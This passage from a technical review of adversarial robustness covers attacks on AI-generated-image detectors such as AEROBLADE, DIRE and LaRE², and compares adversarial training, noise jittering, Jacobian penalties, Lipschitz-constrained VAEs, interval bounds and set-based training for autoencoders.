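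- AEROBLADE applies a threshold to the LPIPS distance between the image and its autoencoder reconstruction.

All three detectors were reliable on unmodified images. Under a 100-step adaptive PGD attack with ε = 8/255, their accuracy fell to nearly 0% on images from all four generators tested. The attack caused the detectors to classify real photographs as generated and generated images as real. Perturbations made for a different detector and a different generator still reduced accuracy to about 50%, mostly because the detectors put every image in the same class.

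In August 2026, Demchenko and colleagues lowered the AUC of AEROBLADE and two similar detectors to 50 or below by perturbing only the generated images, with budgets of 3/255 or 4/255. Light JPEG compression weakened the perturbations slightly, but stronger compression did not restore detection.

Their results suggest that an optional second score in the detector RDD might serve as a defence. The score measures how well the diffusion model can remove noise from the image's code. It became better at detecting the altered images as the perturbation grew, because the attack moved them away from the images the diffusion model was trained on. The improvement was much smaller against the attack on perceptual distance than against the attack on the code.

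Jiang and colleagues tried adversarial training on the two detectors with a trainable classifier. The table gives the accuracy afterwards.

| Generator | DIRE, clean | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², clean | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| FLUX | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

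DIRE lost accuracy on clean images and gained almost none under attack. LaRE² gained some robustness, but only its FLUX result would be useful in practice. Half of the test images were generated, so a detector that labelled every image as generated would score 50% under any attack, which is more than LaRE² scored on the other three generators.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the signal. For DIRE, the attack changed the error map by about 90% of the map's norm, which left little usable signal for the classifier. The relative change was smaller for LaRE².

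DIRE may also have collapsed partly because its classifier was trained against a different attack from the one it faced in the final test. Attacking images through the diffusion model at every training step would have taken too much computation, so Jiang and colleagues computed the error maps once and perturbed them directly, by at most 0.0089 per value. In the final test, the attacker changed the image itself and could use the diffusion model to amplify the change. LaRE² was trained on perturbed images, but the gradients did not account for how the perturbation changed the error map.

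In both cases, adversarial training made the detector's decision more robust but left the reconstruction unchanged, because it updated only the classifier and kept the autoencoder and the diffusion model fixed. Jiang and colleagues report that attacks on the retrained LaRE² changed its error map less than before, and they interpret this as a sign that training limited what the attacker could do to the map. But the same image still produces the same map, so the larger changes remain possible, and the attack only finds different perturbations because it targets a new classifier.

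The collapse of DIRE therefore does not show that adversarial training of an autoencoder would fail. Neither study tried such training for a detector like AEROBLADE, where it would have to lower the worst-case error around generated images, which play the role of normal data, while keeping the errors of real photographs high.

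## How does it compare with noise, smoothness penalties and certified training?

Adversarial training multiplies the computation for each update and guarantees nothing about inputs that the attack misses. Random noise takes less computation. Smoothness penalties limit how sharply the network responds to small changes in its input, and certified training gives guarantees.

| Method | What training minimises | Guarantee for the whole ball |
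|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The error at the worst input the attack finds | None |
| Gaussian noise | The average error over random changes | None |
| Gradient or Jacobian penalty | The clean error plus a measure of steepness at x | None |
| Lipschitz limits | The ordinary loss, with a cap on how far each layer can stretch a change | A bound on output displacement |
| Interval bounds | An upper bound on the loss in the ball | A bound on the loss |
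| Set-based training | The error at the centre of a set of outputs, plus the size of the set | A set that contains every output |

### Adversarial training as a gradient penalty

The derivation of FGSM showed that, in an ℓ∞ ball with a small ε,

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Adversarial training then acts like ordinary training with a penalty on the input gradient. An ℓ2 budget gives the penalty ε‖∇L(x)‖₂ instead. If clean inputs have half the weight in the loss, the penalty is half as large, so an even mixture with budget ε is roughly equivalent to training only on attacked inputs with budget ε/2.

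An engineer can also add a gradient penalty directly. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) lists this among the existing ways to train robust networks.

How small ε must be depends on the clean error. For the two-number autoencoder at x = (1, 0.5), the worst loss is

(0.2 + 1.4ε)² = 0.04 + 0.56ε + 1.96ε²,

and the gradient penalty supplies only the middle term. That term accounts for 97% of the rise in the loss at ε = 0.01, 74% at ε = 0.1 and 49% at ε = 0.3.

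The approximation is least accurate at the inputs the autoencoder reconstructs best. If the network copies x exactly, the gradient of the perturbed-target loss is zero at x, so the penalty has no effect there, even if a nearby input has a very large error. PGD can still find that input because it evaluates the loss away from x.

### What random noise averages away

Training with Gaussian noise replaces the maximum over the ball with an average. Let each coordinate of the noise have standard deviation σ. The noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it to first order, so the gradient term averages to zero. If the network is linear near x, the average losses are

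perturbed target: ‖x − f(x)‖² + σ²‖I − J‖²,

clean target: ‖x − f(x)‖² + σ²‖J‖²,

where the squared norm of a matrix again sums its squared entries. In the two-number example with perturbed targets, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the average loss from 0.04 to 0.05. FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises it to 0.1156.

The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. Suppose an MNIST autoencoder with a 16-number code reconstructs x exactly, and its Jacobian stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and leaves the lengths of 15 others unchanged. An ℓ2 attack of length ε on the clean-target loss can add 100ε². Random noise of typical length ε adds only (100 + 15)ε²/784 on average, or about 0.15ε². Stronger noise would penalise the stretched direction more, but it would also penalise the 15 that aren't stretched.

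With perturbed targets, Gaussian noise also doesn't favor discarding one direction over another. In the earlier example of a 783-number code, an ℓ∞ attack did much less damage when the autoencoder discarded a single pixel than when it discarded an even pattern across the image, but Gaussian noise adds σ² to the average loss in both cases.

### When noise matches adversarial training

Even so, noise can be enough for denoising. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, studied signals in a linear subspace with Gaussian measurement noise. A linear denoiser has to recover the signal while an attacker adds a change of length up to ε. Let S be the average squared length of the signal and N that of the part of the measurement noise inside the subspace. They prove that, in high dimensions, the best symmetric denoiser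 projects its input onto the subspace and multiplies the result by

α = (S − ε√(SN) / √(S + N − ε²)) / (S + N).

This formula holds when ε² is less than S. Against a stronger attacker, the best denoiser returns zero for every input, and the adversarially trained neural networks did the same.

For S = 1, N = 0.25 and ε = 0.3, α is 0.69, compared with 0.80 for ordinary training. The error under attack falls from 0.472 to 0.450, and the error without an attack rises from 0.200 to 0.216. Even the best linear denoiser improves the error under attack only slightly here, because ordinary training already gives a fairly robust denoiser.

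Jittering, or adding extra Gaussian noise during training, leads to a denoiser of the same form. Only α can differ, so the right amount of extra noise gives exactly the robust solution. In the example, the extra noise inside the subspace needs an average squared length of 0.20, more than twice ε² = 0.09. An experiment that replaces attacks with random changes of the same length would therefore use too little noise and underestimate how well jittering can work.

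If the data contain no measurement noise, N is zero and α is 1, so ordinary training already gives the robust solution and jittering only shrinks the output.

In other reconstruction problems, the measurements preserve some directions better than others, and one noise level generally can't produce the best factor for every direction. But the difference may be small. In the earlier example with singular values of 0.1 and 1, the best matrix under attack had factors of 6.7 and 1. Jittering with the noise level that makes the first factor 6.7 lowers the second only from 1 to 0.995. Krainovic and colleagues also found small gaps in their simulations of linear problems.

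They then trained U-Nets, a common type of image-to-image network, on three tasks. To choose the jittering level, they trained networks with different amounts of noise and attacked each with PGD. For removing noise from photographs, jittering matched adversarial training under attack and had a lower error without an attack. For deblurring and for MRI scans with missing measurements, jittering improved robustness, but less than adversarial training did. At large attack budgets, jittering also produced smoother images.

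On the denoising task, jittering took 3.0 GPU hours, the same as ordinary training, while adversarial training with three PGD steps took 9.7. Tuning the noise level can cancel this saving, since four full training runs with jittering would take 12 hours. The theoretical formula predicted the best noise level well for denoising, so a short search might be enough there.

These results are for ℓ2 attacks. Krainovic and colleagues cite an earlier deblurring study in which a network trained with a fixed amount of noise remained vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks.

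### Penalties on the Jacobian

For small σ, jittering is close to adding σ²‖J‖² to the loss, where J is the Jacobian of the whole network. Computing every entry of J for an image takes too long, so Krainovic and colleagues estimated ‖J‖² as ‖Jᵀw‖² for a single random vector w. On greyscale denoising, this penalty made the network about as robust as jittering or adversarial training did. Compared with jittering, it gave less smooth images and slightly higher error without an attack. Each epoch also took four times as long, so the penalty saves little or no time compared with three-step PGD. Penalising large weights worked less well, although for linear denoisers it is equivalent to jittering.

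A contractive autoencoder penalises only the encoder's Jacobian. This makes the code less sensitive to changes in the input, but the output may be as sensitive as before. If the encoder divides every code by 10 and the decoder multiplies it by 10, the penalty falls by a factor of 100 and every reconstruction stays the same. Penalising the Jacobian of the whole network prevents this.

For variational autoencoders (VAEs), *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) relates the Jacobian and the encoder's variance to how large an input change a reconstruction can tolerate. In its experiments, VAEs with smaller Jacobians and larger encoder variances usually tolerated larger changes. Tolerance is measured by how far the reconstruction moves, not by reconstruction error.

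Any penalty on the size of J pushes it towards zero, which suits a denoiser better than a codec.

### Making neighbouring linear pieces alike

The most direct comparison of rival methods on plain autoencoders is in Böing's dissertation. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and applies a different linear formula, Ux + B, in each. Böing's regulariser finds the k pieces closest to a training input and adds

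λ · (1/k) · Σᵢ (‖Uᵢ − U‖ + ‖Bᵢ − B‖)

to the reconstruction loss. U and B belong to the piece that contains the input, Uᵢ and Bᵢ belong to its neighbours, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a gradient penalty, it allows the output to change quickly, as long as the rate of change stays similar from piece to piece. If all the pieces near x had the same formula, the network would be linear there and have no hidden weak spots. A verifier would also have fewer cases to check.

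Böing compared this regulariser with no regularisation and five existing methods:

- Gaussian denoising.
- Weight decay, which penalises large weights.
- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.
- A margin penalty that pushes the borders between pieces away from the training data.
- Robust autoencoders, which separate the data into a part to reconstruct and a part that contains noise and anomalies.

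The five datasets contained time series and similar recordings with 65 to 84 values each, and every network had 55 hidden ReLU neurons. Böing trained ten autoencoders per method on each dataset and used a solver to measure their worst-case ℓ∞ error within 0.1 of the average example of each of the two classes. The solver also measured robustness around these examples, defined as the largest input change for which no output value moves by 0.1 or more.

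Böing's regulariser gave the lowest worst-case error in most cases and about twice the robustness of the other methods. Leading on both measures is stronger evidence than leading on robustness alone, because an autoencoder with a constant output would also lead on robustness. Robust autoencoders had higher worst-case errors than unregularised ones. The margin penalty did not reduce the number of nearby pieces.

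Verification was also fastest for networks trained with Böing's regulariser, and they were the only ones for which every solver run finished. In a separate test on sine waves, the regulariser cut the average verification time by a factor of up to 21 for robustness and 16 for worst-case error. Dropout greatly increased the number of pieces, and many runs reached the 300-second limit. Weight decay made some weights so small that the solver had numerical problems. The results for dropout and weight decay therefore rest on fewer successful runs.

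It is unclear how much the methods increase reconstruction error on clean inputs. Böing tested whether classifiers could still use the codes and found no significant difference in accuracy between the methods, but a code can lose detail needed for reconstruction and still keep the information a classifier needs. The ranking could also change with other noise levels or penalty strengths. On sine waves, denoising autoencoders trained with more noise were more robust, although robustness varied widely among ten networks trained at the same noise level.

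The comparison did not include adversarial training. The Dortmund result on it is encouraging but comes without figures, so we can't place it in this ranking.

### Lipschitz limits for variational autoencoders

A function has a Lipschitz constant of a if its output never moves more than a times as far as its input. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, train VAEs with such limits built into each layer. If the encoder's mean has constant b, the decoder has constant a, and the encoder's standard deviations s are fixed, then

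P(displacement > r) ≤ a²(b²‖δ‖² + 4‖s‖²) / r².

The displacement is the distance between a random reconstruction of x + δ and an independent random reconstruction of x. The guarantee holds for every input, and an engineer can choose its strength before training. By the triangle inequality, adding the clean error and the length of δ would turn this guarantee into a limit on the reconstruction error.

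The guarantee is weak in practice. With a = b = 5, ‖s‖ = 0.1 and r = 8, settings within the range that Barrett and colleagues tested, it covers input changes of length up to 0.22. After such a change, the output has at least a 50% chance of moving by no more than 8, which is as far as flipping 64 pixels from black to white would move it. With a = b = 10, the guarantee covers changes only up to 0.05. In Barrett and colleagues' attacks, the networks tolerated larger changes than guaranteed.

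Reconstruction got worse as robustness improved. With a constant below about 5, reconstruction was too poor for the network to be useful, and above about 10 the VAEs were no more robust than ordinary ones.

### Interval bounds on the loss

Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, bound the VAE's whole training loss, which combines reconstruction error with the KL term. Their method, proVAE, starts with the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for every pixel and computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. In a linear layer, a neuron's upper bound uses the upper end of each input interval with a positive weight and the lower end of each with a negative weight. The final intervals give an upper bound on the loss for every input in the ℓ∞ ball, and training minimises that bound.

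The table gives the average loss on test images. Lower is better, and the certified columns give the upper bound on this loss for attacks up to the training budget.

| Training budget | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary VAE) | 28.36 | — | 76.13 | — |
| 0.01 | 32.35 | 36.06 | 92.74 | 111.55 |
| 0.05 | 36.78 | 44.39 | 105.17 | 193.91 |
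| 0.1 | 43.41 | 54.49 | 138.55 | 296.52 |

Even a budget of 0.01 raised the clean loss noticeably, and at 0.1 the CIFAR10 model's generated images became blurs. The loss includes the KL term, so its increase does not show exactly how much reconstruction worsened.

On a small set of MNIST digits, PGD with ε = 0.1 raised the ordinary VAE's loss from 28.3 to 114.0. The same attack raised the loss of the VAE with certified training at 0.1 from 41.3 to 50.1, and the loss of the one trained at 0.01 from 31.1 to 59.1. On these digits, the VAE trained at 0.1 would have a lower average loss than the ordinary VAE if more than about 17% of inputs were attacked. For the VAE trained at 0.01, the threshold would be about 5%.

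Interval bounds work poorly for the perturbed-target loss because they ignore how the reconstruction depends on the input. A network that copies every MNIST image perfectly has no error, but at ε = 0.1 the intervals allow each pixel to be off by 0.2, which gives a bound of 784 × 0.2² = 31.4 on the squared error. A network that returns the original x for every input in the ball gets a lower bound, 784 × 0.1² = 7.84, although its true worst error is higher than the copying network's. Minimising the bound can therefore train an autoencoder to remove perturbations that it is supposed to reproduce.

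### Training on whole sets of inputs

Set-based methods can preserve that link with zonotopes, which are sets of the form

c + Gβ, with every entry of β between −1 and 1.

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is the zonotope of points c + Gβ, with c = x, G = εI and each entry of β between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. For a non-linear layer, the method uses a linear approximation and enlarges the set to cover the error. Because the same β describes the input and the output, subtracting one expression from the other gives zero error for a linear network that copies its input perfectly. However, passing a zonotope through a linear layer takes about q times as much arithmetic as passing one input, where q is the number of columns in G, and for MNIST G starts with 784 columns.

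Koller and colleagues train on the entire output set, combining an ordinary loss with a measure of the set's size. Their networks matched or outperformed those trained with other robust methods and were easy to verify, but they were all classifiers. Another version of the paper, Koller, Ladner and Althoff's *End-To-End Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, also defines a squared-error loss for regression, which is closer to what an autoencoder needs. They note that training on attacks or upper bounds generally lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

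Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, apply the idea to an encoder and decoder for a simulated drone with a suspended load. The encoder compresses 16 measurements of the drone's state into 8 numbers. Its reconstruction loss is

(1 − τ)‖c − x‖² + τ‖G‖,

where c and G describe the set of reconstructions and τ sets the weight on its size. If the network is linear and the input set is an ℓ∞ ball, G equals εJ, so the second term is a Jacobian penalty. In a non-linear network, the set also accounts for changes in the Jacobian across the ball. Every reconstruction in the set lies within ‖c − x‖ + √q‖G‖ of x, which gives an upper bound on the clean-target error.

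Wu and colleagues use the sets mainly to check safety. With uncertain measurements, the simulated drone passed through a gate without a collision in all five trials when the controller checked the whole set of codes, and in one of five when it checked a single code. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reconstruction loss. The bounds on the encoder also did not prove that the flights were safe, because the model that predicted how the codes would change was too inaccurate.
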